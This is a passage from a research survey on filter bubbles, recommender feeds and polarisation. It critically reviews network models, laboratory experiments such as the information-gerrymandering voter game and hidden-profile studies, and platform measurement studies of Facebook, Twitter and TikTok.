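Chitra and Musco ran this model on two real networks, one of 548 Twitter users discussing the 2013 Delhi election and one of 556 Reddit users who had posted in a politics forum. They measured polarisation as the sum of squared distances from the average opinion. With ε at 0.5, polarisation rose about 60-fold on the Twitter network and 700-fold on the Reddit network. Disagreement on the Reddit network also rose for ε below 0.7, even though the administrator's task was to reduce it.

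These multiples are less dramatic than they sound. Polarisation per person cannot exceed 1, so before a 700-fold rise it must have been below 0.0015, which means a typical opinion was within 0.04 of the average on a scale from −1 to 1. An ε of 0.5 is also a substantial intervention. On an artificial network, changing 20 per cent of the link weight raised polarisation by 180 per cent.

A community with two equal groups shows why such networks are sensitive. One group has private opinions of 1 and the other of −1, and each person has on average k links to the other group. By symmetry, the groups settle at z and −z. If each person also has j links within her own group, then

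z = (1 + jz − kz) / (1 + j + k)

which simplifies to z = 1 / (1 + 2k). The links within the group cancel out. With ten cross-group links per person, the groups settle at about 0.05 and −0.05. With five, they settle at 0.09 and −0.09, and with one, at 0.33 and −0.33. Chitra and Musco call this *fragile consensus* and prove that nearly the same formula holds for large random networks of this kind. Cutting the cross-group links from ten to one multiplies polarisation by 49.

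Personalisation produces camps in this model because people already hold opposed private opinions and the administrator weakens the links between those who disagree. Personalisation cannot move the whole town towards the Courier, because the average opinion stays fixed, as it does in Papachristou and Kleinberg's model.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the administrator's goal, equal to a constant times the sum of the squared link weights. Dividing attention equally among ten friends gives a sum of 0.1, while dividing it equally between two gives 0.5. The administrator therefore does better by spreading small changes over many links. With this penalty, polarisation rose by at most 4 per cent and disagreement by at most 5 per cent, whatever the value of ε.

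Chitra and Musco regard the penalty's effect on disagreement as negligible for the platform, and it is when compared with not filtering at all. But unrestricted filtering had reduced disagreement on the Twitter network, and a platform that adopted the penalty would lose that reduction.

Users can also cut links themselves. In simulations in *Local Edge Dynamics and Opinion Polarization* (2021), people dropped contacts they disagreed with, and the platform suggested friends of friends to replace them. Polarisation rose substantially only when both happened, except in dense random networks, where friends of friends are much like strangers. When replacements were random, new links between the groups kept forming.

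Feeds can also make like-minded people more likely to meet. In *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*, Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2019) added this tendency to a model where people influence each other only if their opinions are close, and found that opinions then split into more groups. In *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026), by contrast, simulated societies could still reach consensus when people were matched by opinion. In those that did, the matching tended to prevent high polarisation before they agreed.

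### Remedies for camps

The remedies in this literature aim to bring camps together, which does not necessarily help a minority source. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System and Users' Opinions*, simulated an endless video feed. Users receive one video at a time, and each video has a stance between −1 and 1. A user may like the video, dislike it or do neither, and the longer she watches, the more it can change her opinion. The recommender then scores each stance by her past reactions, her watching time and the stance's popularity with other users, and favours high-scoring stances.

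In one model of personalised video feeds, populations with mostly neutral opinions were the most likely to polarise, while populations that started out polarised did not become more so. Personalised content can pull neutral people in either direction, which splits the population into camps. When the feed had few stances to choose from, including neutral content reduced polarisation. Showing popular videos to everyone also reduced it.

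The second remedy could raise the risk of lock-in. Users in this model do not talk to each other, so only popularity connects their feeds. A viral video reduces the differences between people by showing them the same thing. If the Courier makes the viral videos, the remedy for camps could create the shared lean that a group must have to become blind to the Gazette, though Davidson and Ye did not test for this.

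In the model from *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026), users respond to creators, to their own contacts and to their initial opinions, while each creator drifts towards their audience. If the recommender only gives each user the closest match, the creators form clusters.

Their alternative takes account of everyone who can influence the user within d steps in the social network. A small d gives users content closer to their own views but produces more clusters. A large d reduces clustering at the cost of satisfaction, which Schüepp and colleagues define as the closeness of the content to the user's opinion. They measure clustering by comparing a user's average distance from her own cluster, a, with her average distance from the nearest other cluster, b:

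(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

With distances of 0.1 and 0.5, the score is 0.8, which indicates distinct clusters. Neither measure would reveal lock-in, because if everyone in town held the Courier's view and watched only the Courier, satisfaction would be perfect and there would be no second cluster.

Another common proposal is to mix in content that differs from the user's opinion. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), a small initial difference between two groups grows into stable polarisation, and occasional contrary recommendations weaken the feedback loop but also reduce engagement somewhat. This could help the Gazette if the added content were chosen to differ from the town's view. However, the best mixture is hard to design. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) shows that a recommender can be optimal by its designer's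 chosen measure and still make opinions unstable, and that for some measures no optimal recommendation exists.

### A definition of forming, lasting and dissolving

People call many outcomes filter bubbles, so a definition they can check is useful. *Logics of Filter Bubbles* (Li and Yan, 2026) defines a bubble by two distances, ε and a larger one, η. Any two members must be at most ε apart in their attitudes, and every member must be more than η away from every outsider. Suppose distance is the share of ten yes-or-no questions on which two people differ, with ε at 0.1 and η at 0.4. A group is then a bubble if its members differ from each other on at most one question and from everyone else on at least five.

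In Li and Yan's system, a feed is a fixed rule that assigns each person exactly one item, which may depend on her current attitudes, and specifies her attitudes afterwards. Everyone updates at once. A bubble *forms* if the group meets the definition only after the update, *persists* if the group meets it both before and after, and *dissolves* if the group meets it only before. Li and Yan call a bubble a "filter bubble" only if it forms or persists under a given feed. They prove that a mechanical procedure can always decide whether a statement in their logic holds in every possible network.

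Under this definition, a bubble can dissolve without any member changing her mind, because one outsider who comes close enough to the group breaks the separation. If the group is the whole town, there are no outsiders and the second condition holds automatically, so a unanimous town counts as a bubble. The definition therefore covers a bubble shared by everyone as well as separate camps, but it also covers a town that agrees because the evidence is good.

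### Assumptions about readers

All of these results depend on how people react to what they see, which the modellers assumed rather than measured. Gottron and Schwagereit say they have no data on how often people rate messages as relevant, so they try a range of values. Nobody knows the value of λ for a real feed, yet in De Marzo and colleagues' model, raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 reduces the largest group likely to agree from 810,000 people to 88.

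Chitra and Musco's model also assumes that the platform's administrator aims to reduce disagreement, on the theory that people engage with what they agree with. But X's published formula also rewards posts for the replies they are likely to get, and people reply to posts that make them angry. A feed built to attract replies might strengthen some of the links that the administrator would cut.

Seeing opposing views may also make people hold their own more strongly, a reaction that most of these models exclude. Perra and Rocha cite evidence that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation, but in their model a post for B can only make users more likely to adopt B. If the reaction is common, adding contrary content could increase polarisation. *A general framework to link theory and empirics in opinion formation models* notes that personalisation has increased polarisation in some models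 and reduced it in others, depending on how opinions change.

Keijzer and Mäs (2022), in *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization*, argue that to settle the question, researchers need to measure how individuals respond to one another, what reaches them locally, and how the whole network is connected. The network may also change in response to the feed. *Curation Algorithms and Filter Bubbles in Social Networks* finds that algorithms increase polarisation when people's connections are fixed, but that the effect is less clear when the algorithm also influences how many friends people follow and how good the content is.

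Even the example of the resident with ten items a day depends on such an assumption. Suppose that she reads every Gazette item but skips half of the Courier's, perhaps because the Courier's items repeat each other, and that skipped items leave the odds unchanged. The same loop, starting from the same 55 per cent, then reduces the Courier's share to 5 per cent by day eight.

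## Laboratory experiments on groups with uneven information

Laboratory researchers can decide who hears whom and observe how people respond, whereas the models have to assume those responses. One such experiment found that the arrangement of links can tilt a group's vote towards one side even when both sides are the same size and every member has the same number of listeners.

### The voter game

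In *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*, Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019) recruited 2,520 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play an election game in groups of 24. The researchers randomly split each group into a yellow party and a purple party of 12 players each. For 240 seconds, players could change their voting intention while an on-screen poll showed how a few other players currently intended to vote.

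A party needed more than 60 per cent of the final vote to win, or at least 15 of the 24 votes. If it won, its members received $2 each and the members of the losing party received 50 cents each. If neither party reached 15 votes, the game ended in deadlock and nobody received either sum.

Neither party can win with its own members alone, so a win requires at least three people to vote for the other side. A purple player earns $2 if her loyal vote completes a purple win and 50 cents if her defection completes a yellow one. She should therefore defect only if her vote is more than four times as likely to complete a yellow win as a purple one. She can judge this only from her poll. Players knew that the poll covered just part of the group, but they could not see the rest of the network.

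In the baseline games, every poll showed three players from each party. Each party won about a quarter of these games, and the rest ended in deadlock. Stewart and colleagues used the games to estimate how people react to polls, and *Predicting Voting Outcomes in the Presence of Communities, Echo Chambers* (Bara, Lev and Turrini, 2022) lists the averages. Players stayed loyal more than 90 per cent of the time when their poll pointed to a win for their own party or to deadlock. When it pointed to a win for the other party, they stayed loyal 60 per cent of the time early in the game and 57 per cent later. Some players never defected. The result therefore depends mainly on how many members of each party see a poll in which they are losing.

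### Influence assortment and the influence gap

Let Δ be the share of the players in someone's poll who belong to her own party. Her *influence assortment* is

a = Δ, if Δ is at least ½

a = −(1 − Δ), if Δ is below ½

A player's assortment is positive if she mostly sees her own side and negative if she mostly sees the other. A party's assortment is the average over its members, and the *influence gap* is one party's average minus the other's. The formula gives 0.5 for an evenly split poll, but Stewart and colleagues report an assortment of zero for the baseline games. They must have treated ties separately.

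A network of six yellow and six purple players, each with a poll of three, avoids ties:

| Players | Yellow players in poll | Purple players in poll | Assortment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six yellow | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Three of the purple | 2 | 1 | −2/3 |
| The other three purple | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Yellow's average is 2/3 and purple's is 1/6, so the influence gap is 0.5 in yellow's favour. The links can be arranged so that every player appears in exactly three polls, which gives the two parties equal total influence. But nine of the twelve players see a yellow majority. Half of purple's influence goes to three purple players whose polls contain only purple players. In three other purple players' polls, yellow narrowly outnumbers purple.

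If everyone reacts as the baseline players did on average, yellow starts with about 7.1 of the 12 votes, or 59 per cent, before the defections change other people's polls. Stewart and colleagues call this *information gerrymandering*, after the drawing of electoral districts so that one party wins more seats than its votes warrant.

### What happened in the games

The researchers fitted their model of voters to the baseline games and used it to predict the results of four other arrangements. In two of these, *zealot bots* replaced some players and always showed an intention to vote for their own party.

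| Arrangement | Average vote for the favoured party, or for yellow if neither was favoured | Games with a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Even polls (baseline) | 48% | 55% |
| Influence gap of 0.5 | 57% | 45% |
| Six bots placed to help one party | 53% | 18% |
| Both parties equally closed in | 51% | 15% |
| Bots placed to help both parties | 50% | 0% |

With a gap of 0.5, the favoured party's vote reached 67 per cent, or 16 votes, but averaged 57 per cent, or 13.7 votes. That average is less than two votes above the party's own membership and not enough to win. The favoured party won significantly more often than its rival, but over half of these games ended in deadlock. MIT News' *How “information gerrymandering” influences voters* reported that one party won up to 60 per cent of the time, which cannot be right because only 45 per cent of the gerrymandered games had a winner. The model's prediction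 of 60 per cent was for the favoured party's share of the vote.

The model predicted that the bots would shift the vote towards their party and make it win more often than its opponent. The vote did shift, but the difference in wins was not significant (P = 0.2). Fewer than one in five of these games had a winner, so there were few wins to compare. The corresponding result without bots is only moderately strong (P = 0.02, on a one-sided test). The team also enlarged its sample after data collection had begun, because one arrangement was producing fewer wins than expected, and updated its preregistration accordingly. The evidence that gerrymandering shifts the vote share is stronger (P = 0.003).

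When both parties were closed in, neither gained an advantage, and the share of games with a winner fell from 55 to 15 per cent. Average earnings from the vote therefore fell from about 69 cents a player to 19. Yet a party at a disadvantage can close the gap only by having its members see more of one another, so each side has a reason to move towards this outcome.

### How the game differs from a community fed by sources

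In the model with one-way sources, the Courier wins because it has more total influence than the Gazette. In the voter game, the human players all had equal influence, so only the arrangement of the links could favour one party. An auditor would therefore have to check which side each person sees, because counting how often each side appears in people's feeds would miss this kind of bias.

The bots are closer to the Courier, since they send out intentions and take nothing in. Unlike unopposed stubborn agents in many of the models, they did not win everyone over. The party with the six bots averaged only 12.7 votes, less than one vote above its membership. Four minutes may have been too short for the bots to have their full effect, but the human players who never defected are probably a more important reason, because they gave the other party stubborn members too.

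Players also had a stake in the result, whereas residents arguing about their water are trying to establish a fact. A purple player who votes yellow has not come to think that yellow is right. In the University of Houston's *How Do Social Networks Shape Political Decision-Making?*, Alexander Stewart says the advantage comes from using the network to convince more opponents "that they need to compromise". The only fact in question for players is how others will vote, which the polls help determine, but residents' beliefs don't affect whether their water is contaminated.

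The game is therefore good evidence that uneven links can change what a group does, but only indirect evidence about how those links change its members' beliefs. It is most relevant to decisions where people want to end up on the same side as everyone else, such as tactical voting.

### Larger networks and real ones

Stewart and colleagues then simulated 100,000 large networks in which a few members had many more links than the rest. The influence gap still predicted the result. Some networks skewed the vote by as much as 40 per cent, and a party half the size of its rival could win a majority.

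They also looked for influence gaps in real politics. For legislatures, they used bill co-sponsorship as a sign of who influences whom, and found significant gaps in six of eight European chambers. In the US Congress, Democrats were the more assorted party until the mid-1990s, when Republicans nearly caught up. Online, the gap favoured Republicans among political blogs in 2004 and in Twitter mentions in 2010, but it favoured Democrats in the news people consumed in 2016. The 2016 data came from only 938 Twitter users, according to the team's popular article in The Conversation, *Here's what happens when political bubbles collide*.

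Many of these gaps are as large as those that moved the vote by more than 10 per cent in the model and the experiment. The connections are therefore uneven, but nobody showed that the gaps had changed a real vote. Legislators can learn their colleagues' intentions in other ways, and two people who sponsor a bill together may already have agreed.

The influence gap may also be a poor predictor of the vote in tightly knit communities. Bara and colleagues applied the same voter behaviour to simulated groups of 20 people, starting from separate cliques and then rewiring some links at random. When the parties were equal in size, the correlation between the gap and the final vote was below 0.3 in the networks they report. Stewart and colleagues deliberately created a large gap, whereas one that arises by chance may often be too small for its effect to show amid the random variation among so few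 voters.

When the party sizes varied, the gap predicted the final vote well, but a simple count of each party's initial supporters did better in almost every setting. The count explained 88 per cent of the variation in the vote, the gap 84 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent, so knowing how supporters were arranged slightly improved on the count alone.

Lee and Hsiao (2025), in *When Networks Mislead*, simulated voters judging which of two candidates would govern better, a question with a correct answer in the model. The 1,000 voters exchanged estimates for 500 rounds. Partisans exaggerated in favour of their own candidate in every round, while independents reported honestly. In one run, the better candidate's true quality was 77.9 and the other's was 46.4. Supporters of the weaker candidate came to rate their own candidate at about 90 and the rival at about 40, and only a fifth of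 them voted as they would have with full information. Among independents, that share rose from 80 to nearly 90 per cent.

On average, voters did worst when the candidates differed by a moderate 20 to 30 points, because exaggeration could still hide the difference. Raising the share of independents from a sixth to a half increased correct voting from 55 to 75 per cent. Putting independents in the best-connected positions also helped.

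However, partisans in this simulation give no weight to the other party, and independents give no weight to either. These weights build in the partisans' isolation and the independents' resistance to exaggeration, so the simulation cannot show that a group would become blind to a source that none of its members rejects.

### Facts that only one person knows

Groups can neglect information even without a filter or a lopsided network. In a *hidden-profile* task, the facts that all members share favour one option, while the complete set of facts favours another. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, give an example with three people, seven arguments for A and four for B. All three people know the four arguments for B and one of the arguments for A, and each knows two more arguments for A that the others don't. Each person therefore starts out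 preferring B by four to three, although their combined arguments favour A by seven to four.

For the experiment itself, students read about three candidates for student body president and then met in groups of four to choose one. Candidate A was the best. In one version of the experiment, the researchers divided the facts as follows, leaving aside neutral ones:

| Candidate | Full profile | What each member read |
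|---|---|---|
| A | 8 good points, 4 bad | 2 good points, 4 bad |
| B | 4 good points, 4 bad | 4 good points, 1 bad |
| C | 4 good points, 4 bad | 1 good point, 1 bad |

Each of A's good points and each of B's bad points was known to only one member. The researchers had told the students that other members might have information they lacked. When everyone read the full profiles, 83 per cent of 18 groups chose A. When the facts were divided in this or a similar way, 18 per cent of 38 groups chose A. Discussion did not correct the bias, and in the version shown in the table, support for B rose from 61 per cent of members beforehand to 75 per cent afterwards.

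Stasser and Titus explain this partly by chance. The more people know a fact, the more likely it is that someone will mention it. Suppose each member independently has a 0.3 probability of mentioning any fact she knows. The probability that a fact comes up is then 1 − 0.7⁴, or 0.76, if all four members know it, but only 0.3 if one does. On average the group hears 2.4 good points and about 3 bad ones about A, and about 3 good points and 1.2 bad ones about B. The discussion favours B even if nobody is trying to promote him. People also tend to argue for the candidate they already prefer, which adds to the bias.

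Many later experiments had the same result. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that hidden-profile groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. Larger groups spent a greater proportion of their discussion on shared facts. The experiment in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* gave members the same preferences and paid them according to their choice, but most groups still chose the inferior option.

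### Hearing the missing facts is not always enough

An obvious remedy is to get people to say what only they know. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts everyone already knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

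But people can also hear the missing facts and disregard them. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt removed the group discussion. Participants first studied their own partial information about a personnel decision, then read a record of a discussion in which all the facts came out. They still hardly ever found the best option. This is the nearest experimental parallel to blindness to a source, because participants receive the information and their choice stays the same. The cause is different, though, because the experimental effect comes from how each person judges new facts after forming a preference, while the blindness in the mathematical model comes from averaging.

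Repetition may also mislead people. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes part of the problem to members' failure to correct for the repetition of shared arguments, which they mention and repeat more often than unshared ones. The receivers in the model also fail to correct for repetition.

Evidence on whether disagreement protects a group is mixed. Stasser and Titus divided the facts in some groups so that members would split between B and C, expecting this to prompt a more thorough discussion. These groups chose A no more often than the others did. All seven groups that chose A despite the divided facts had, by chance, at least two members who favoured A from the start. By contrast, *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) describes dissent as an aid to good decisions.

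This research suggests that the town with two outlets could neglect the Gazette even if residents read as many of its stories as the Courier's. Suppose every resident has seen the same four Courier stories, and each has also seen four Gazette stories that nobody else has read. Each resident's reading is balanced, but when they meet, they will mostly talk about the Courier stories. A personalised feed could produce this pattern by showing popular stories to everyone and dividing the rest among different users. Measuring each person's mix of sources would not detect the pattern, because it depends on how much people's reading overlaps.

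### Unequal audiences and questions of fact

A few other experiments vary how many people each member can reach, which brings them closer to the model with one-way sources. Discover Magazine's *Motivated minorities win!* describes 81 experiments in which 36 people in a network had a financial reason to agree on one of two options. Well-connected minorities had the advantage, so a minority can prevail over the majority if enough people hear it.

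In the experiments in *Swing voters curse in social networks* (2016), the voters all want the same thing but do not know which option will bring it about. Uninformed voters can sensibly follow an expert they listen to. But if an expert with a large audience is wrong, the error gets too much weight, and the group may do worse than if nobody had talked before the vote. The laboratory results agreed with the theory on how the network changes the outcome. This setting has much in common with the Courier's, because the voters care about a fact, a few people provide most of the information, and the group can go wrong without anyone being biased.

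Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* reports an online experiment in which people estimated quantities such as the calories in food. Talking improved the group's estimates when influence was spread out and worsened them when it was concentrated. However, unequal influence does not always make a group less accurate. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and concluded that the network's effect also depends on how the first guesses are distributed.

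For example, suppose the true figure is 100 and five people guess 80, 90, 100, 110 and 1,000. The average is 276, so the group would do better following any one of the first four people than weighing everyone equally. If the last guess were 130, the average would be 102, and only one person would beat it. A dominant source is therefore more dangerous when people's independent errors would otherwise cancel out.

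### Strangers, deadlines and fixed links

Random assignment is the main strength of these experiments, but a four-minute game cannot show whether a group would keep its opinion over time. Nobody in the voter game introduced strong new evidence for the losing side, and the groups of students met only once.

Groups that play for longer can abandon a consensus they have reached. In the repeated voting game in *Consensus Formation and Change are Enhanced by Neutrality*, participants paid a small amount to vote, earned a reward if they voted with the majority, and could abstain for free. Groups switched from one consensus to the other, passing through periods when many people abstained. A unanimous round therefore doesn't show that a group is locked in, at least where people can stop supporting one side without joining the other.

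Participants in the voter game also could not choose their links. When people can choose, they sometimes seek out those who disagree with them, as the title of *Humans strategically avoid connecting to others who agree* indicates. The participants in that experiment had to coordinate, which gave them more reason to find out what the other side was doing than someone reading the news for pleasure has.

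Strangers also share information differently from friends. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve. Groups of strangers were the most likely to name the right suspect when everyone had the same clues. But when only one member knew each critical clue, groups that included people who knew each other did better, because they pooled what they knew while strangers just added up their opinions. Experiments on strangers may therefore overestimate how much a town of neighbours would overlook.

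## Measurements of how unevenly people are connected to sources

The receivers in Matta and colleagues' filter-bubble simulation heard one group of sources about nine times as much as the other. Researchers have looked for similar imbalances in browsing records, Twitter networks, Facebook's internal data and the feeds of test accounts. They disagree about how common filter bubbles are, partly because they measure different things.

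### Four measures of a news diet

Researchers often measure the diversity of one person's sources by *entropy*. If p is the share of her items that comes from a given source and n is the number of sources, then

diversity = −Σ (p × log p) / log n

The result is 0 if everything comes from one source and 1 if all sources have equal shares. A resident whose feed carries nine Courier items for each Gazette item scores 0.47.

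The diversity of a whole community is the same formula applied to all its members' items pooled together. It can be much higher than any one member's. If half of the town's feeds favour the Courier by nine to one and the other half favour the Gazette by the same ratio, each resident scores 0.47 but the town scores 1.

Another common measure is the share of a person's exposure that comes from like-minded sources. A Courier supporter who gets 45 of her 50 items from the Courier has a like-minded share of 90 per cent.

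The *reach* of a minority source is the share of its output that gets to a given person. If the Gazette publishes 200 items in a month and a resident sees ten of them, its reach is 5 per cent. If her feed carries 100 news items that month, those ten make up 10 per cent of her exposure.

The table compares three towns in which half of the residents start out favouring each outlet.

| Measure | Every feed favours the Courier 9 to 1 | Every feed favours the resident's preferred outlet 9 to 1 | Every feed is even |
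|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity per person | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Diversity of the whole town | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |
| Average like-minded share | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Gazette's average share of a feed | 10% | 50% | 50% |

Average like-minded exposure is the same in the town where every feed favours the Courier as in the town with even feeds. In the first town, the Courier's supporters get 90 per cent of their news from the outlet they prefer and the Gazette's supporters get 10 per cent from theirs, which averages 50 per cent. But the first town is the one at risk of lock-in, so researchers who measure only like-minded exposure could miss a bubble that everyone shares. The diversity of the whole community and the minority source's share of feeds are better tests for such a bubble.

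### A bubble on one measure and none on another

Bozdag, Gao and colleagues (2014), in *Does Offline Political Segregation Affect the Filter Bubble?*, applied several measures to 1,981 Dutch and 1,746 Turkish Twitter users, whom they began tracking in January 2013. They sorted prominent accounts into five political groups in the Netherlands and nine in Turkey, then counted how many posts from each group reached each user. With retweets included, average source diversity was 0.68 for the Dutch users and 0.62 for the Turkish ones, and the researchers saw no filter bubble in these figures.

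They then looked at posts from minorities, which they defined as parties with few or no seats in parliament and members of parliament from an ethnic minority. Minority accounts wrote about 15 per cent of the posts in both countries. Their posts made up 23 per cent of what an average Dutch user received from the prominent accounts, but only 2 per cent for an average Turkish user. More than half of the Turkish users received less than 5 per cent of the minorities' posts. A Turkish user could therefore hear from several of the larger groups and almost never from the smaller ones.

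The diversity scores are also less reassuring than they look. If one group supplied about two thirds of a user's posts and the other groups split the rest equally, she would still score 0.68 with five groups or 0.62 with nine.

Nikolov, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Online Filter Bubbles*, measured diversity for a whole community. They used 106 million clicks on links from search engines, email and social media, made by people on Indiana University's network between 2006 and 2010. Because diversity tends to rise with the number of clicks, they compared samples of equal size. Clicks from social media went to a significantly narrower set of sites than clicks from search engines, and the same was true for news sites alone. In illustrative samples of 50 links, entropy (not divided by log n) was 5.4 bits for search, equivalent to clicks spread evenly over about 42 sites, and 4.2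 bits for social media, equivalent to about 18 sites.

These records did not identify users, so the researchers used AOL search logs and Twitter posts to test whether a community's diversity reflects that of its members. The correlation between the two was 0.8 in both datasets. However, Nikolov and colleagues counted sites rather than opinions, and 18 sites may cover more sides of a dispute than 42 that all reprint the same agency report. Social media in 2010 also had little in common with a video feed in 2026.

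Whether Facebook's feed ranking appears to separate people depends on the measure used. *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón et al., 2023) used data on 208 million American users around the 2020 election. Its segregation index is 0 if liberals and conservatives see the same news and 1 if they have no news in common. The index was high for the news that users could have seen, higher for the news the feed displayed, and higher again for the news they engaged with. The rise between the first two stages suggests that ranking added to the separation.

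Messing objects in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that this rise appears only when the researchers count by website. When they count each article or video separately, segregation is on average the same before and after ranking. For example, suppose 100 conservatives all watch one video on a website and 100 liberals all watch another video on the same site. Counting by website gives an index of 0, because everyone visited the same site, while counting by video gives an index of 1.

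Messing is right to prefer the finer count, and González-Bailón and colleagues themselves warn that counting by website understates segregation. The finer count weakens the case against the ranking algorithm, but it also gives much higher segregation at every stage, which strengthens the case that liberals and conservatives on Facebook see different news. Neither count would detect a bubble that both groups share, because the index would be 0 if liberals and conservatives all got the same nine-to-one mix in favour of the Courier.

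Browsing records can also provide evidence both for and against filter bubbles. Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, studied the browsing histories of 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online. Reaching news through social networks and search engines was associated with greater ideological distance between people, but also with more exposure to the side they liked less.

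These two results are compatible. Suppose that when people go straight to a news site, left-leaning readers use one at −0.1 on a scale of ideology and right-leaning readers use one at +0.1. The sites are 0.2 apart, and neither group sees the other's site. On social media, suppose each reader gets 70 per cent of her news from a site at 0.5 on her own side and 30 per cent from a site at 0.5 on the other. The average positions of the two groups' news are then −0.2 and +0.2, so the distance between them has doubled, but each reader now gets almost a third of her news from the other side.

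### Supply, choice and ranking

Whom people follow can make their feeds lopsided even without an algorithm. In Turkey, minorities wrote 15 per cent of the posts, but their posts made up only 2 per cent of what users received because of whom those users followed. Ranking cannot explain the gap, since Bozdag and colleagues counted everything that a user's contacts posted or retweeted, whether or not Twitter displayed it prominently.

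Messing divides selection on Facebook into four stages: everything people share on the platform, what a user's friends share, what appears in her feed, and what she clicks on. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, followed 10.1 million American users through these stages. They found that users' own choices limited their exposure to opposing views more than the feed's ranking did. According to Nikolov and colleagues, friendships, ranking and clicks together reduce exposure to opposing views by more than 25 per cent for conservatives and close to 50 per cent for liberals, compared with a random selection of news. They also point out that nobody gets a random selection in ordinary life, so the comparison exaggerates how much Facebook reduces exposure.

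In *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024) note that research on Google Search also found choice to be more important than ranking. Their study covers 1,231 news sites from 2017 to 2020. The gap between the news that liberals and conservatives engaged with widened at two points, which they link to two major updates of Facebook's feed. Engagement rose at the first point and fell at the second, so a wider gap did not always come with more engagement. The timing suggests that the feed matters, but politics and publishers' output were changing in the same years. The study scores whole websites, so Messing's objection applies to it too.

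"Choice" is an imprecise term for what happens before ranking, since platforms suggest friends, pages and groups. Messing acknowledges that the 2015 study left these suggestions out. They could matter a great deal, because the 2020 data showed far more segregation in news from pages and groups than in news from friends. David Lazer, who co-led that research, told Northeastern Global News that people keep friends they disagree with but have no reason to follow a page they disagree with (*Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says*).

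Researchers can remove human choice by using test accounts. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 audits run in New York, Texas and Georgia over 27 weeks. Most accounts first watched up to 400 videos favouring one party, then watched whatever the app recommended for six days. Republican accounts received about 11.5 per cent more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5 per cent more content from the opposing side, most of it attacking Democrats.

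A preprint of the study, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), helps separate supply from ranking. Among the political videos recommended to all the partisan accounts, the Republican share exceeded the Democratic share by about 20 percentage points. Ibrahim and colleagues then calculated the gap that would result if TikTok recommended videos in proportion to likes, comments, followers and similar figures. All 48 variants of the calculation gave a smaller Republican lead than the real one, and most gave a Democratic lead. Publicly visible popularity therefore does not explain the skew. TikTok's recommendations may depend on data that outsiders cannot see, such as how long people watch each video.

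The TikTok accounts were in two kinds of bubble. Ordinary personalisation gave each party's accounts more of their own side's content than neutral accounts got, and the platform as a whole also leaned toward one side. Four of the most-followed channels, including those of Ben Shapiro and Tim Walz, never appeared to accounts of the opposite party. The audit measures what TikTok offers rather than what people watch, because test accounts watch whatever comes next, while people can skip a video or close the app.

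The direction of the lean varies by platform. *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* cites the same team's 2023 audit of YouTube, which found a left-leaning skew in the United States. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 test accounts on X during the 2024 election. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), they found that right-leaning accounts benefited most from the posts that X showed to people who did not follow the author. Morosini and colleagues also found a rightward tilt on X after the election. A person who uses both YouTube and X might therefore get a more even mix than someone who uses only one.

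### Are most news diets mixed?

The argument that filter bubbles are rare depends on looking at everything people read and watch. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) covers about 97,500 people in 48 markets. Social media and video networks are now the most widely used way of getting news, at 54 per cent, but television and news organisations' own sites and apps are close behind, at 52 and 51 per cent. Only 12 per cent of people get their news solely from social media and video networks, and 3 per cent solely from individual creators. People who get news from creators use more traditional media than average. 45 per cent of people prefer news that does not take sides, more than twice as many as prefer news that shares their point of view.

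Flaxman and colleagues also report that people got the vast majority of their online news by going directly to news sites' home pages. Those records predate TikTok, and the habit has weakened since. The Reuters Institute reports that use of news sites and apps has fallen by 12 percentage points since 2020.

Online contacts are also more politically mixed than physical neighbours. In *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation*, Brown, Ventura and colleagues (2025) matched about 950,000 Twitter users to American voter records. They compared the share of each user's 1,000 nearest neighbours who belonged to her party with the share among the accounts she followed. A user would score 0.7 offline if 700 of those neighbours belonged to her party, and 0.6 online if she followed 40 accounts with a known leaning and 24 of them matched her party.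 Both Democrats and Republicans were more segregated offline than online. Among the demographic groups, only older Republicans were more segregated online.

The comparison assumes that a followed account and a neighbour are equally likely to expose someone to the other party. This is doubtful because many people never discuss politics with their neighbours. Brown and colleagues tested the assumption by surveying 2,270 people, and found that people's estimates of how their neighbours vote matched their estimates for friends and colleagues fairly well. But the same people made all three estimates, and someone who doesn't know how her colleagues vote may assume they vote like everyone else around her. If the result holds, it matters for the model with one-way sources, where neighbours who mostly favour one party can outweigh a balanced feed.

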